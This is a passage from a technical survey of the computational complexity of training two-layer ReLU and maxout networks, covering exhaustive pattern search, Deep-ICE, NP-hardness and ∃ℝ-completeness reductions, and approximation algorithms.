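Part of this work is redundant because swapping two units does not change the network. The search needs only one ordering of each combination. Three units can be ordered in up to six ways, so this reduces the 446 million programs to 74.6 million, which would take about 21 hours at the same speed. The saving is at most a factor of m! and does not change the exponent of n.

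Repeated inputs add no new hyperplanes, so they don't increase the number of patterns to try. Froese and colleagues point out that if each coordinate takes at most σ different values, there are at most σᵈ distinct points, however large n is. With three yes-or-no features, there are at most eight distinct inputs and at most 128 patterns. Two units then require at most 256² = 65,536 programs, even for a million training examples.

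### One-dimensional inputs

Arora and colleagues treat the case d = 1 separately, because their inequality 2·C(n, d) ≤ nᵈ fails there. With a single input, the network's output is a continuous piecewise linear function. Their routine guesses which gaps between neighbouring training points contain the breakpoints, then fits a line to the points between each pair of consecutive breakpoints.

Neighbouring lines must meet inside the guessed gap. The lines aⱼx + bⱼ and aⱼ₊₁x + bⱼ₊₁ cross at (bⱼ₊₁ − bⱼ)/(aⱼ − aⱼ₊₁), which is a ratio of unknowns, so this condition is not linear as written. To make it linear, the routine also guesses whether the slope rises or falls at each breakpoint. If it rises, the right-hand line must lie on or below the left-hand one at the start of the gap, and on or above it at the end. If it falls, both inequalities reverse. The appendix has these inequalities the wrong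 way round, which would force the two lines to coincide.

More seriously, the routine searches over functions with m pieces as if they were networks with m units. By a lemma in the same paper, a network with m units can have m breakpoints and therefore m + 1 pieces. For the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels 0, 0 and 1, the single unit max(0, x) fits perfectly. With m = 1, however, the routine searches only straight lines, and the best of them has a loss of 1/6. That line is also negative at x = −1, so a single unit with output sign +1 could not produce it.

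With one input and a bias, a unit can produce at most 2n patterns, so the general search solves at most (4n)ᵐ convex programs. This is polynomial in n for fixed m, as the theorem requires, so this case needs no special routine.

### A ReLU at the output

In the networks so far, the output is a plain sum. Boob, Dey and Lan (2018), in *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network*, add another ReLU after it and study the case of two hidden units:

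F(x) = θ max(0, w₀ + s₁ max(0, a₁(x)) + s₂ max(0, a₂(x))),

where a₁ and a₂ are affine functions of the input, w₀ is a bias, and θ, s₁ and s₂ can be restricted to +1 and −1 by the same rescaling as before. Fixing the patterns of the hidden units is no longer enough, because the outer maximum remains. The output unit needs a pattern of its own.

The two hidden patterns divide the training points into four groups, according to whether both hidden units are active, only the first, only the second, or neither. Within each of the first three groups, the argument of the output unit is an affine function of x. A hyperplane therefore separates the points where the output unit is active from those where it is inactive, and the algorithm can list these divisions as it does for a hidden unit. In the last group, the argument is w₀ for every point, so there are only two cases, w₀ ≥ 0 and w₀ ≤ 0.

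Once the algorithm has made these guesses, every maximum is either linear or zero, which leaves a least-squares problem with 2d + 3 unknowns and at most 3n + 1 linear constraints. There are O(n²ᵈ) choices for the hidden patterns and O(n³ᵈ) for the three divisions, so the algorithm solves O(n⁵ᵈ) convex programs in all.

For fixed d this is still polynomial, but the exponent is two and a half times that of the same network without the outer ReLU. Suppose the hidden patterns divide 20 points in the plane into four groups of five. Three of these groups can then each be divided in up to 22 ways, so one pair of hidden patterns gives up to 22³ = 10,648 combinations, compared with one for the network without the outer ReLU. Some of these combinations are impossible, because the same two functions a₁ and a₂ determine all three divisions. The search can still include them, because the constraints rule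 out any weights that do not fit the guess.

### Concave losses

Squared error gives large errors a lot of weight, so a single outlier can shift the whole fit. A loss such as the square root of the absolute error is less sensitive to outliers because it grows more slowly as the error increases. However, this loss is concave in the absolute error, which makes the program for a fixed pattern non-convex. Froese and colleagues still search over signs and patterns, but they enumerate corners instead of solving a convex program.

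For a fixed pattern, the sign constraints describe a region with flat faces, where the prediction error on each training point is linear in the weights. Setting each of the n errors to zero gives n equations that cut the region into pieces, and no error changes sign inside a piece. The absolute errors are therefore linear on each piece, and the loss is concave. A concave function that is bounded below takes its minimum over such a piece at a corner, if the piece has one. Froese and colleagues show that every non-empty piece has a corner, after reducing the input dimension if the data lie in a lower-dimensional space.

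A corner is the unique solution of m(d + 1) independent equations, each taken from the nm boundaries of the sign constraints or the n zero-error equations. For every choice of m(d + 1) equations from these nm + n, the algorithm solves the linear system, discards any solution that violates the sign constraints, and evaluates the loss at the rest.

The three-point problem with one unit and the square-root loss shows how this works. When all three points are active, the region's only corner is a = b = 0, where the loss is √2 + 1 ≈ 2.41. The zero-error equations add more candidates:

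| Equations | a, b | Outputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = a and a + b = 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.22 |
| b = a and b = 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 2, 4 | 1.73 |
| b = 2 and a + b = 1 | −1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 1.73 |
| b = 2 and a + b = 0 | −2, 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 3 |

The solution in the first row is also the optimum over all patterns and both signs. It fits two of the points exactly, so all of its error is on the third, while the least-squares solution, 0.5x + 1, misses all three.

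The total running time is 2ᵐ (nm)^O(dm) poly(n, d, m), again polynomial in n for fixed d and m. In practice, this takes much more computation than training with a convex loss, which requires solving only one small convex program per guess. With 20 points in the plane and three units, a single guess here leaves 80 equations from which to select nine, or about 2.3 × 10¹¹ possible selections.

### Deep-ICE: minimising the number of misclassified points

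In classification, the goal is often to minimise the 0–1 loss, which is the number of training points the network misclassifies. This loss changes in whole-number steps as the weights change, so neither convex programming nor the argument about concave losses applies directly. *Deep-ICE* (He, Miao and Little, 2026) minimises it by enumeration on a graphics processor.

The proofs and experiments mainly concern a maxout unit, which outputs the largest of m linear functions. It assigns a point to the positive class when at least one of these functions is positive. The positive region is therefore a union of m half-spaces, and the patterns of the m hyperplanes determine every prediction. Once the patterns are known, no weights remain to be optimised, so counting the errors replaces solving a convex program.

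The algorithm takes its candidate hyperplanes from the data. If the training points are in general position, any d of them determine one hyperplane, which gives C(n, d) candidates. Moving a hyperplane slightly can put each of its d points on either side. Deep-ICE stores each candidate's predictions on all n points, forms every combination of m candidates, and tries the possible orientations (which side of each hyperplane is positive). The predictions for one set of orientations also give those for the fully reversed set, which halves the work. The algorithm generates combinations recursively and discards them after evaluation, so it never holds all of them in memory.

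There are at most nᵈᵐ combinations, and checking each one takes time proportional to n for fixed m, so the total time is O(nᵈᵐ⁺¹). On synthetic data with two inputs, the measured run time grew as n^1.91, n^3.95 and n^6.11 for one, two and three hyperplanes. These exponents are below the predicted 3, 5 and 7. Doubling the data therefore made the search with two hyperplanes about 15 times slower.

The largest exact result that He and colleagues describe in detail for more than one hyperplane is on a real dataset of 704 points with two inputs. These points determine 247,456 lines, which form 30.6 billion pairs. Each pair has four orientations, giving 122,468,448,960 configurations, and the search takes minutes. The best pair misclassifies 16 points, and the best single line misclassifies 19. A run of gradient descent on the same maxout unit misclassified 25, and it had placed one of its two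 lines outside the data, where the line had no effect. Gradient descent was at a disadvantage because it minimised a smooth substitute for the number of errors.

### Larger datasets

For larger problems, He and colleagues select a smaller dataset, called a coreset, and solve that exactly. They shuffle the data, divide it into blocks and run the exact algorithm on each block. They keep the blocks that produced the best solutions, merge them, remove duplicates and repeat until the remaining data are small enough for a final exact run. The result is optimal for the selected points but may not be optimal for the full dataset.

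They compared this method with gradient descent on 11 public datasets, using five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the rest, five times. The table gives six of the results for two hyperplanes. The times for Deep-ICE run until it first finds a solution with fewer errors than its competitors, not until it has proved a solution optimal.

| Points n | Inputs d | Test accuracy, Deep-ICE | Test accuracy, gradient descent | Seconds, Deep-ICE | Seconds, gradient descent |
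|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 5 | 88.0% | 56.0% | 0.3 | 13.0 |
| 704 | 2 | 97.6% | 97.0% | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| 1,146 | 9 | 81.4% | 76.2% | 20.4 | 16.2 |
| 1,941 | 27 | 75.3% | 71.7% | 850 | 13.2 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 97.8% | 97.0% | 622 | 18.7 |
| 51,433 | 3 | 86.7% | 79.7% | 3.3 | 73.2 |

Deep-ICE had the higher average test accuracy on all 11 datasets, with one, two and three hyperplanes. All the two- and three-hyperplane results in this comparison came from coresets. Only five results came from running the exact algorithm on the full training set, and all five models have a single hyperplane, which makes them ordinary linear classifiers.

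The training accuracies show that the coreset solutions are not always optimal. On the 72-point dataset, accuracy falls from 89.5% with two hyperplanes to 84.4% with three, although adding a hyperplane cannot make the optimum worse. On the dataset with 27 inputs, gradient descent with three hyperplanes reaches a training accuracy of 78.3%, compared with 76.7% for the coreset solution.

Two of the five exact results are also puzzling because a competing method, which optimises expected accuracy, scored higher. It reached 79.5% on the 72-point training data, compared with 74.6% for the supposedly exact optimum, and 77.8% compared with 77.1% on a 502-point dataset. No linear classifier can beat the true optimum on the same training points, so the models differed, the data splits differed, or those runs were not exact.

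The reported test accuracies may also be too high. He and colleagues write that a large set of candidate solutions allows selection by "validation or test performance", which would inflate the accuracies if they used test points to choose among candidates. In a separate experiment with single hyperplanes, lower training error did not reliably lead to lower test error. They listed every solution with fewer training errors than a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. When the hyperplanes passed exactly through d training points, between 17% and 62% of these solutions, depending on the dataset, also did better than the support vector machine on the test data.

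### Whether Deep-ICE was the first

In their paper's title, He and colleagues call Deep-ICE the first globally optimal algorithm for minimising 0–1 loss in two-layer ReLU and maxout networks. The claim needs the restriction to 0–1 loss because Arora and colleagues had already given an exact algorithm for convex losses. That earlier work came without an implementation and took the list of patterns as given, so He and colleagues dismiss it as "more like a conjecture". Both criticisms are fair in practice, but the theorem has a proof, and Brand and colleagues supplied the missing procedure for listing the patterns in 2023. Although He and colleagues mention the extension to concave losses, they also describe the earlier methods as restricted to convex ones.

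The claim is plausible for maxout units, although an earlier result covers the case of zero errors. Boob and colleagues cite a 1988 result by Megiddo that, for a fixed dimension and a fixed number of hyperplanes, it is possible to decide in polynomial time whether the hyperplanes can separate two sets of points. Deep-ICE also finds the minimum when some errors are unavoidable, and it comes with working code.

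For ReLU networks the claim lacks support. He and colleagues argue that m hyperplanes and their orientations determine the decision boundary there as well, but this fails when the output signs differ. Consider the network

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, c(x − 1)).

For every positive c, the first unit is active when x > 0 and the second when x > 1. At x = 3 the output is 0.6 for c = 1.2 and −1 for c = 2. The two networks put this point in different classes even though their hyperplanes, orientations and output-weight signs are the same, so a search over these alone cannot distinguish them.

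The cutting method of Froese and colleagues suggests a repair. For fixed patterns and signs, the network's output on each training point is linear in the weights, so the n equations f(xᵢ) = 0 cut the region into pieces on which the number of errors is constant. Checking every piece and every shared boundary would find the true minimum. For fixed d and m, the running time would still be polynomial in n, but the straightforward bound on the number of pieces has a higher exponent than the dm + 1 stated for Deep-ICE.

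## 2018 to 2026: how hard exact training is in the worst case

The exhaustive search takes time 2ᵐ nᵈᵐ poly(n, d, m), which is exponential in both the input dimension d and the width m. Arora and colleagues left open whether, for a fixed input dimension, an algorithm could run in time polynomial in the size of the data, the width, or both.

New proofs were needed to show that ReLU training becomes hard as the dimension grows, and these began to appear in 2018. Several papers, including the one by Arora and colleagues, traced the hardness to a late-1980s proof by Blum and Rivest, but that proof is about units that output only 0 or 1. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, write that they do not see how to derive the ReLU result from it.

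### What a hardness proof establishes

Complexity theorists study training as a yes-or-no question, namely whether some network with m units has a training loss of at most a given number. A problem is in the class NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. It is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has such an algorithm. The usual way to prove that training is NP-hard is a reduction, a fast procedure that turns any instance of a known NP-hard problem into a training set. Some network reaches the given loss on that training set exactly when the answer to the original instance is yes, so a fast training algorithm would also solve the original problem quickly.

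If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms, but it leaves open how much longer an algorithm must take. The 3-SAT problem is to set N true-or-false variables so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in N.

Even when d is small, it matters whether the exponent of n depends on d. Running times of 2ᵈn² and nᵈ are both polynomial in n for fixed d, but for n = 1,000 and d = 10, the first is about 10⁹ steps and the second is 10³⁰. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time g(d) · nᶜ, where g is any function and the exponent c does not depend on d. Researchers believe that no such algorithm exists for problems that are W[1]-hard in d, and the ETH implies this.

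### Training a single unit is NP-hard

Two groups independently proved in 2018 that minimising the squared error of one ReLU is NP-hard. Dey, Wang and Xie (2019), in *An Approximation Algorithm for training One-Node ReLU Neural Network*, reduce from subset sum, which asks whether some numbers in a list add up to a target. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* gives a short proof by reduction from set cover, which asks whether k of M given subsets of a set together contain all its elements.

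The unit gets one weight per subset, which should be −1 if we choose the subset and 0 if we do not. It also has two auxiliary weights, and a few training points push these towards 1 and a small number ε. The remaining training points are of two kinds:

- For each element, the unit's argument is 1 plus the weights of all subsets that contain the element, and the label is 0. The unit fits this point if we choose at least one of those subsets.
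- For each subset, the argument is ε plus the weight of the subset, and the label is ε. If we choose the subset, the argument is negative, the unit outputs 0, and the squared error is ε².

A cover by k subsets therefore gives a loss of kε². Conversely, the proof shows that any weights with a loss of at most kε² identify a cover by at most k subsets. The reduction depends on the ReLU's kink because two chosen subsets may contain the same element. The unit's input for that element is then 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and the ReLU still outputs the required 0. A linear unit would output −1, which would add to the loss.

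Goel and colleagues prove that it is also NP-hard to find weights whose squared error is within a factor of the minimum that grows faster than any power of log(nd). In these hardness proofs, however, the input dimension grows with the size of the problem. The set cover proof uses M + 2 dimensions, so it doesn't rule out an algorithm that is polynomial for fixed d. It also doesn't settle whether the exponent of n has to increase with d.

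### Why the exponent has to grow with the dimension

Froese and colleagues settled this for a single ReLU by showing that, under the ETH, no algorithm can train it in time g(d) · n^o(d), whatever the function g. Here o(d) is an exponent that grows more slowly than linearly in d, such as √d.

The hardness proof starts from the multicoloured clique problem, which asks whether a graph with N vertices in k colours contains k vertices, one of each colour, with an edge between every two of them. Under the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), no algorithm solves this problem in g(k) · N^o(k) time for any function g.

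The reduction gives each colour two input dimensions, so d = 2k. It places the vertices of each colour at different points on the unit circle in that colour's two dimensions, sets their other coordinates to zero, and gives them label 1. For every two vertices that cannot be in the same clique, because they have the same colour or no edge connects them, it adds many copies of their midpoint with label 0.

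Suppose the unit's output is clearly positive at two vertices that share a colour or are not adjacent. The input to the ReLU is linear in the data point, so its value at the midpoint is the average of its values at the two vertices and is also clearly positive. The error at the midpoint, multiplied by the number of copies of that point, exceeds the allowed loss. The vertices where the output is clearly positive must therefore form a clique with at most one vertex per colour. At every other vertex the unit outputs roughly 0 instead of 1, so it can reach the allowed loss of N − k only if its output is clearly positive at k vertices.

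Conversely, a clique of the right kind always gives suitable weights. A line can separate any single point on a circle from the others, so two dimensions per colour are enough. The weights combine one such cut for each colour, making the ReLU's argument 1 at the chosen vertices and at most −1 at all others. The argument is then at most 0 at each forbidden midpoint. The unit fits the k chosen vertices and all midpoints, and has an error of 1 at each of the remaining N − k vertices.

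The number of training points is polynomial in N. For squared error, fewer than 16N³ copies of each midpoint suffice. An algorithm that trained one unit in g(d) · n^o(d) time would therefore find cliques faster than the ETH allows. Exhaustive search takes n^O(d) time for one unit, so better algorithms can reduce the exponent by at most a constant factor. The proof does not rule out an algorithm that takes n^(d/2) time, for example.

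The result holds when the loss is the sum of |error|ᵖ for any positive p, and also when it is the number of points with nonzero error. It holds even when all labels are 0 or 1 and each input has at most four nonzero coordinates. Froese and colleagues find it surprising that training is this hard for a single ReLU unit, because a ReLU is almost a linear model, and linear models are easy to train.

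The maximum error over all points is an exception, because Froese and colleagues can train one unit for this loss in polynomial time in any dimension. For the unit's error on a point with label y to be at most γ, its argument must be at most y + γ and, if y > γ, at least y − γ. Otherwise the lower bound is unnecessary because an output of 0 is close enough. So we only need to know which labels are larger than the optimal γ. A binary search over the sorted positive labels finds them with about log n linear programs. On the three-point problem, the best unit for this loss is max(0, 0.5x + 1.25), which has an error of 0.75 at each point.

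### When a perfect fit exists

One unit is also easy to train in the zero-error case, where some network of the given width fits the data exactly. The labels then determine the pattern. If yᵢ is positive, the unit must be active and xᵢ·w = yᵢ. If yᵢ is zero, the condition is xᵢ·w ≤ 0. These conditions are linear, so a single linear program finds the weights or shows that none exist.

With two units, a label of 1 could come from either unit or from both. This ambiguity is enough to make the problem NP-hard. Goel and colleagues prove NP-hardness for every fixed width m ≥ 2, building on an earlier construction by Vu. They start from the problem of colouring vertices with m colours so that no group of vertices in a given collection is all one colour.

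The network has one input coordinate for each vertex and one unit for each colour. Suppose for now that all output signs are +1. For each vertex, a training point with a 1 in that vertex's coordinate has label 1, so at least one unit must give the vertex a positive weight, and that unit determines the vertex's colour. For each group, a training point with a 1 in every member's coordinate has label 0. If all members had the same colour, that colour's unit would add only positive weights and have a positive output, so an exact fit requires at least two colours in each group.

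A network with negative output signs could cancel such outputs, so the construction adds points that only m positive units can fit. These points form 2ᵐ − 1 clusters with positive labels, and each cluster requires a different linear function. With m positive units, the output can be positive under every combination of units except the one with no active units, which gives 2ᵐ − 1 combinations. If any unit has a negative sign, the output also cannot be positive when only that unit is active, so at most 2ᵐ − 2 combinations remain. Two clusters would then have to share a combination and therefore a linear function, so an exact fit is impossible.

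Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for two or more units can guarantee a loss within any fixed factor of the optimum, because it would have to return a perfect fit whenever the optimum is zero. Goel and colleagues note that, under the ETH, no algorithm trains two or more units exactly in 2^o(n) time. When the dimension grows with the data, trying all 2ⁿ lists for each unit is close to the best possible in its dependence on n.

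### Two inputs and many units

The colouring construction needs many dimensions and few units. Froese and Hertrich (2024), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, do the opposite: they use two input dimensions and let the number of units grow. Their building block is a strip made from four units. With t = x₂ − s·x₁, it is

f(x) = max(0, t + 2) − max(0, t + 1) − max(0, t − 1) + max(0, t − 2).

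At t = 0 this gives 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, and at t = 3 it gives 5 − 4 − 2 + 1 = 0. The output is 1 for t between −1 and 1, falls to 0 at t = −2 and t = 2, and stays at 0 beyond those points. In the plane, this is a raised strip with slope s.

The training data can restrict the slope s to a short list of values. Along each of three closely spaced vertical lines, the labels go from 0 to 1 and back to 0. Fitting these points uses up all the kinks that four units can produce, so the network has to be a strip. A few more points with label 0 then exclude unwanted slopes. For the slopes −1, 0 and 1, these points are (4, 2), (4, −2), (−4, 2) and (−4, −2). At x₁ = 4, the strip with slope 0 extends from height −2 to 2 and the strip with slope 1 from height 2 to 6, so both output 0 at (4, 2). A strip with slope 0.5 is centred on that point and outputs 1 there, which contradicts the label. Only strips with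 one of the three intended slopes fit the data, so the continuous weights encode a choice among three options.

Froese and Hertrich use such choices to encode a version of 3-SAT. Each clause lists three variables, and the question is whether some assignment makes exactly one variable in each clause true. Each clause gets a strip with three possible slopes, one for each variable that could be the true one. Each variable gets a strip with two possible slopes, one for true and one for false.

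The choices must also agree with each other. For each variable in a clause, the construction adds a training point with label 1 where the clause's strip for selecting that variable would cross the variable's strip for "false". The strips start far enough apart that no others reach this point, so the output there is the number of these two strips that the network contains.

| Clause selects this variable | Variable is | Output at the crossing | Fits label 1 |
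|---|---|---|---|
| yes | true | 1 | yes |
| yes | false | 2 | no |
| no | true | 0 | no |
| no | false | 1 | yes |

A perfect fit therefore exists exactly when the original problem has a solution. Froese and Hertrich illustrate the construction with three clauses on five variables, which gives 279 training points and 32 units. Trying all 2⁵ = 32 assignments solves the original problem immediately, whereas exhaustive search over activation patterns could require solving up to about 10¹⁶⁶ convex programs.

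This answers one version of the question from Arora and colleagues. Unless P = NP, no exact training algorithm runs in time polynomial in both n and m, even for d = 2. Padding the inputs with zero coordinates extends the result to every larger fixed dimension. The full convex program of 2020 does not contradict this result, because it requires a very wide network and adds a weight penalty to the loss.

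The proof leaves open whether a network with two inputs could be trained in g(m) · nᶜ time, where c does not depend on m. Such an algorithm would still take time exponential in the width, but unlike in the exhaustive search, the exponent of n would not grow with each added unit.

Finding the smallest sufficient network is also hard, at least with two hidden layers. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves this for every fixed input dimension, including d = 1.

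### Four units, and the easier convex case

Training one unit is easy when a perfect fit exists, but the difficulty of training four units still depends on the dimension d. Froese and Hertrich prove that finding a perfect fit with four units is W[1]-hard in d and, under the ETH, takes more than g(d) · n^o(d) time. They reduce from the problem of separating two point sets Q and R with two hyperplanes, so that every segment from a point of Q to a point of R crosses at least one of the hyperplanes.

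In the training set, the points of Q have label 1 and those of R have label 0. Each segment also contains two added points, one near its end in Q with label 1 and one near its end in R with label 0, so the labels along it are 1, 1, 0, 0. To fit them, the network's output must bend downwards to leave the value 1 and then upwards to level off at 0. A downward bend requires a unit with output sign −1, and an upward bend requires one with sign +1. Every segment therefore crosses the hyperplane of at least one unit of each sign. Among four units, at most two have the less common sign, and their hyperplanes separate Q from R.

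For the other direction, we are given two separating hyperplanes. Two units can form a step of height 1, so four units can form a step up at one hyperplane and a step down at the other, which fits all the labels. This works because the original hardness proof produces instances where all of Q lies in one region between the hyperplanes and R lies in the two neighbouring regions. It remains open whether a perfect fit with two or three units is fixed-parameter tractable in d.

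The problem becomes easier if every output sign is +1, which makes the network a convex function. For this case, Froese and Hertrich give an algorithm that finds a perfect fit, or shows that none exists, in 2^O(m²d) time multiplied by a polynomial in m and the size of the data. The exhaustive search guesses a full pattern for one unit at a time. Their algorithm instead takes one training point at a time and guesses which of the m units are active on it, choosing from 2ᵐ possibilities.

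What keeps the number of guesses small is that max(0, u) is never less than u or 0. For any subset of the units, the sum of their arguments xᵢ·wⱼ is therefore at most the network's output. For each remaining point and each subset, the algorithm uses a linear program to find the smallest value this sum can have under the guesses made so far. There are three cases:

- If the smallest value is above the label, no weights can fit the point, and the algorithm abandons this branch.
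- If it equals the label, the algorithm can assign that subset to the point without guessing.
- If it is below the label, assigning the subset to the point adds a new equation and reduces the dimension of the set of allowed weights by at least one.

There are only m(d + 1) weights, so the algorithm makes at most m(d + 1) + 1 guesses in a row. Two units in the plane therefore give at most 4⁷ = 16,384 branches, however many training points there are. With 1,000 points, the exhaustive search would solve about 10¹² programs. The method fails with mixed signs, because a negative unit can make the output smaller than the sum of a subset of the other units. It also requires a perfect fit, since training even a single unit is W[1]-hard when some error is unavoidable.

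### Two outputs

For networks with one output, the training problem is in NP. Given the activation patterns and output signs of a good network, anyone can confirm that it exists by solving the corresponding convex program and checking the loss. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) show in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* that the problem is ∃ℝ-complete with two outputs, so it is probably no longer in NP.

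Each unit then has two output weights, α and β, and contributes αmax(0, x·u) to one output and βmax(0, x·u) to the other. We can absorb the size of α into u as before, but β remains unknown. Where the unit is active, the second output contains the product of β and u, so the problem is still non-convex even after we fix every pattern.

Bertschinger and colleagues prove that training with two inputs and two outputs is complete for the complexity class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals. This class contains the problems that can be efficiently translated into deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. "Complete" means that training is in the class and is as hard as anything in it. Researchers widely believe that ∃ℝ is strictly larger than NP. If so, guessing patterns and signs cannot reduce training with two outputs to easy subproblems, although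 it can with one output.

The theorem holds even when the goal is a perfect fit and the data contain only 13 different labels. If all labels lie on one line, the problem reduces to a single output and is in NP again. Earlier results were for less ordinary networks. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), Zhang proved ∃ℝ-completeness in 1992 for networks with some weights fixed in advance, and Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow proved it in 2021 for networks with specially chosen connections between units.

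Bertschinger and colleagues' work also implies that some datasets with whole-number inputs and labels can be fitted perfectly only with irrational weights. A computer cannot store such weights exactly as decimals or fractions, although rounded weights may give a very small loss. Their paper left open whether this approximate version of the problem is in NP.

In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) avoid this difficulty by restricting the problem to rational weights whose length in bits is polynomial in the size of the problem. With this limit, training a ReLU network of any depth is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP. Checking a proposed set of weights and computing the exact gradient both take polynomial time.

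Numbers can grow much longer in networks whose units apply a polynomial such as u² than in ReLU networks. Squaring a number roughly doubles its length, so after 50 layers a number could have about 2⁵⁰ times as many digits as at the start, whereas each layer of a ReLU network adds only roughly the length of its weights. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that training deep networks with polynomial units is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. Their proof uses an artificial loss that depends on a single bit of the output, and they obtain a somewhat weaker result for the standard hinge loss.

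The limit on weights therefore removes the extra difficulty of ∃ℝ for ReLU networks, but exact training remains NP-hard. The limit also rules out any perfect fit that needs irrational weights, so a dataset that could be fitted perfectly without the limit may have no perfect fit under it.

### Accepting a small additive error

Since even approximating the minimum error to within a fixed factor is intractable for two or more units, Goel and colleagues instead allow the average squared error to exceed the optimum by a small amount ε. A fixed ε is meaningful only if the data values are bounded, because multiplying all inputs and labels by 1,000 multiplies the squared error by a million. They therefore require every input and every unit's weight vector to have length at most 1, and every label to be between −m and m.

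Their algorithm randomly samples on the order of m⁴/ε² training points and runs the exhaustive search on them, trying every list of zeros and ones for each unit.

With high probability, every allowed network's average loss on the sample is within ε/2 of its average loss on the full data. The best network on the sample therefore has an average loss on the full data within ε of the best allowed network's. The required sample size doesn't depend on n or d, so neither does the number of guesses. The total time is 2^O(m⁵/ε²) poly(n, d).

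The method is of theoretical interest only. For one unit and ε = 0.1, the proof uses a sample of more than 100,000 points, which gives over 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ lists to try. In low dimensions, trying only producible patterns could greatly reduce the number of lists, but the exponent would then depend on d again. If a perfect fit exists, on the order of m²/ε points suffice, apart from logarithmic factors, and the exponent falls to roughly m³/ε.

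For a single unit, the running time's dependence on ε is probably the best possible. Goel and colleagues show that, under a new hypothesis about graphs, no algorithm achieves 2^o(1/ε²) poly(n, d) time for all ε. The hypothesis is about choosing κ vertices with as many edges among them as possible, and it implies that even getting a constant fraction of the maximum number of edges takes exponential time.

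In their reduction, the unit has one weight per vertex, which should be 1/√κ for the chosen vertices and 0 for the rest. The loss on one group of training points favors having about κ weights of this size. Another group has one point per edge, and the unit's output on that point is positive only if both endpoints are chosen. All these points have labels far above the unit's possible outputs. Raising the output from 0 to a small u therefore reduces the squared error (1 − u)² by about 2u, so even small differences in the number of edges between chosen vertices noticeably change the loss. For a graph with N vertices, the average loss differs by about 1/√N between a good choice of vertices and a bad one. Setting ε to that value makes 1/ε² proportional to N, so a 2^o(1/ε²) algorithm would contradict the hypothesis.

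Requiring the algorithm to return a ReLU is part of the difficulty. A 2017 algorithm instead returns a function based on a low-degree polynomial, and reaches the same accuracy for one unit in 2^O(1/ε) poly(d) time. When two or more units can fit the data perfectly, Goel and colleagues rule out 2^o(1/ε) poly(n, d) time under a stronger form of the ETH. *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (2026) derives a similar limit for algorithms that receive examples one at a time and must always predict with a network of the given width.

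These lower bounds rely on datasets built to encode hard problems, and training can be easier on other data. For example, *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for one ReLU unit when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution.

### Trying only a polynomial number of patterns

For a single unit, Dey and colleagues reduce the number of guesses in a different way. Points with labels of zero or less need no guess, because their squared error (max(0, u) − y)² is already convex in u and can stay in the program unchanged. Only points with positive labels make the problem non-convex. If the unit is inactive on one of these, the error is y², so the optimal unit is more likely to be inactive on points with small labels than on those with large ones.

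The algorithm sorts the positive labels and chooses a whole number q. In each guess, the unit is inactive on all points up to some position in this order and on at most q − 1 other points, and active on the rest. There are O(n^q) guesses in any dimension, and each requires solving one convex program.

The programs don't need sign constraints. For a point guessed to be active, the algorithm uses the loss (u − y)², which is never below the true loss when y is positive. For a point guessed to be inactive, it uses y² if u ≤ 2y and (u − y)² otherwise. This function is convex and never below the true loss. A wrong guess can therefore overstate a solution's loss but never understate it, which avoids the false perfect fits seen earlier.

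Dey and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is at most n/q times the optimum. If the optimal unit is inactive on fewer than q points with positive labels, the algorithm tries that set and finds the optimum. Otherwise, let y be the qth largest label among those inactive points, so the optimal loss is at least qy². One of the algorithm's guesses makes the unit inactive on the q − 1 of these points with larger labels and on every point with a label of at most y. This guess wrongly deactivates at most n − q points, each adding at most y² to the loss. The total is at most the optimum plus (n − q)y², which is at most n/q times the optimum.

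On the three-point problem with q = 1, there are three guesses: the unit is active on both points with positive labels, inactive only on the one with label 1, or inactive on both. The first guess gives the known global optimum, 0.5x + 1. When a perfect fit exists, the algorithm always finds one, because its error is at most n/q times the optimal error, which is zero.

The guarantee is weak on other data. For 1,000 points with positive labels and q = 2, the algorithm solves about 500,000 convex programs to get within a factor of 500 of the optimum. The known hardness results don't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm with a much better factor.

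The guarantee improves if the labels come from a real ReLU plus Gaussian noise. Let τ be the standard deviation of the noise and Δ² the variance of the unit's argument. As n grows, the ratio to the optimum is then at most

3/2 + (2 + 2Δ²) / (τ√(2π)),

which is about 3.1 when τ = Δ = 1. A single convex program achieves this, the one that treats every point with a positive label as active. In experiments by Dey and colleagues, the algorithm with an added heuristic did better than gradient descent, and using its solution as the starting point for gradient descent also worked much better than gradient descent alone.

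## 2020: one convex program that contains every pattern

Exhaustive search solves one small program for every combination of patterns, so its running time is exponential in the number of units m. In 2020, Pilanci and Ergen published a single convex program whose size does not depend on m. It contains every pattern one unit can produce, and its solution shows which patterns an optimal network uses. However, the program solves a somewhat different training problem, with weight decay and no fixed limit on the number of units.

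### Weight decay as a penalty on lengths

The training objective of Pilanci and Ergen is

½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (β/2) Σⱼ (‖uⱼ‖² + αⱼ²),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and β > 0 sets the strength of the weight decay. If X has a column of ones, the penalty covers the biases too.

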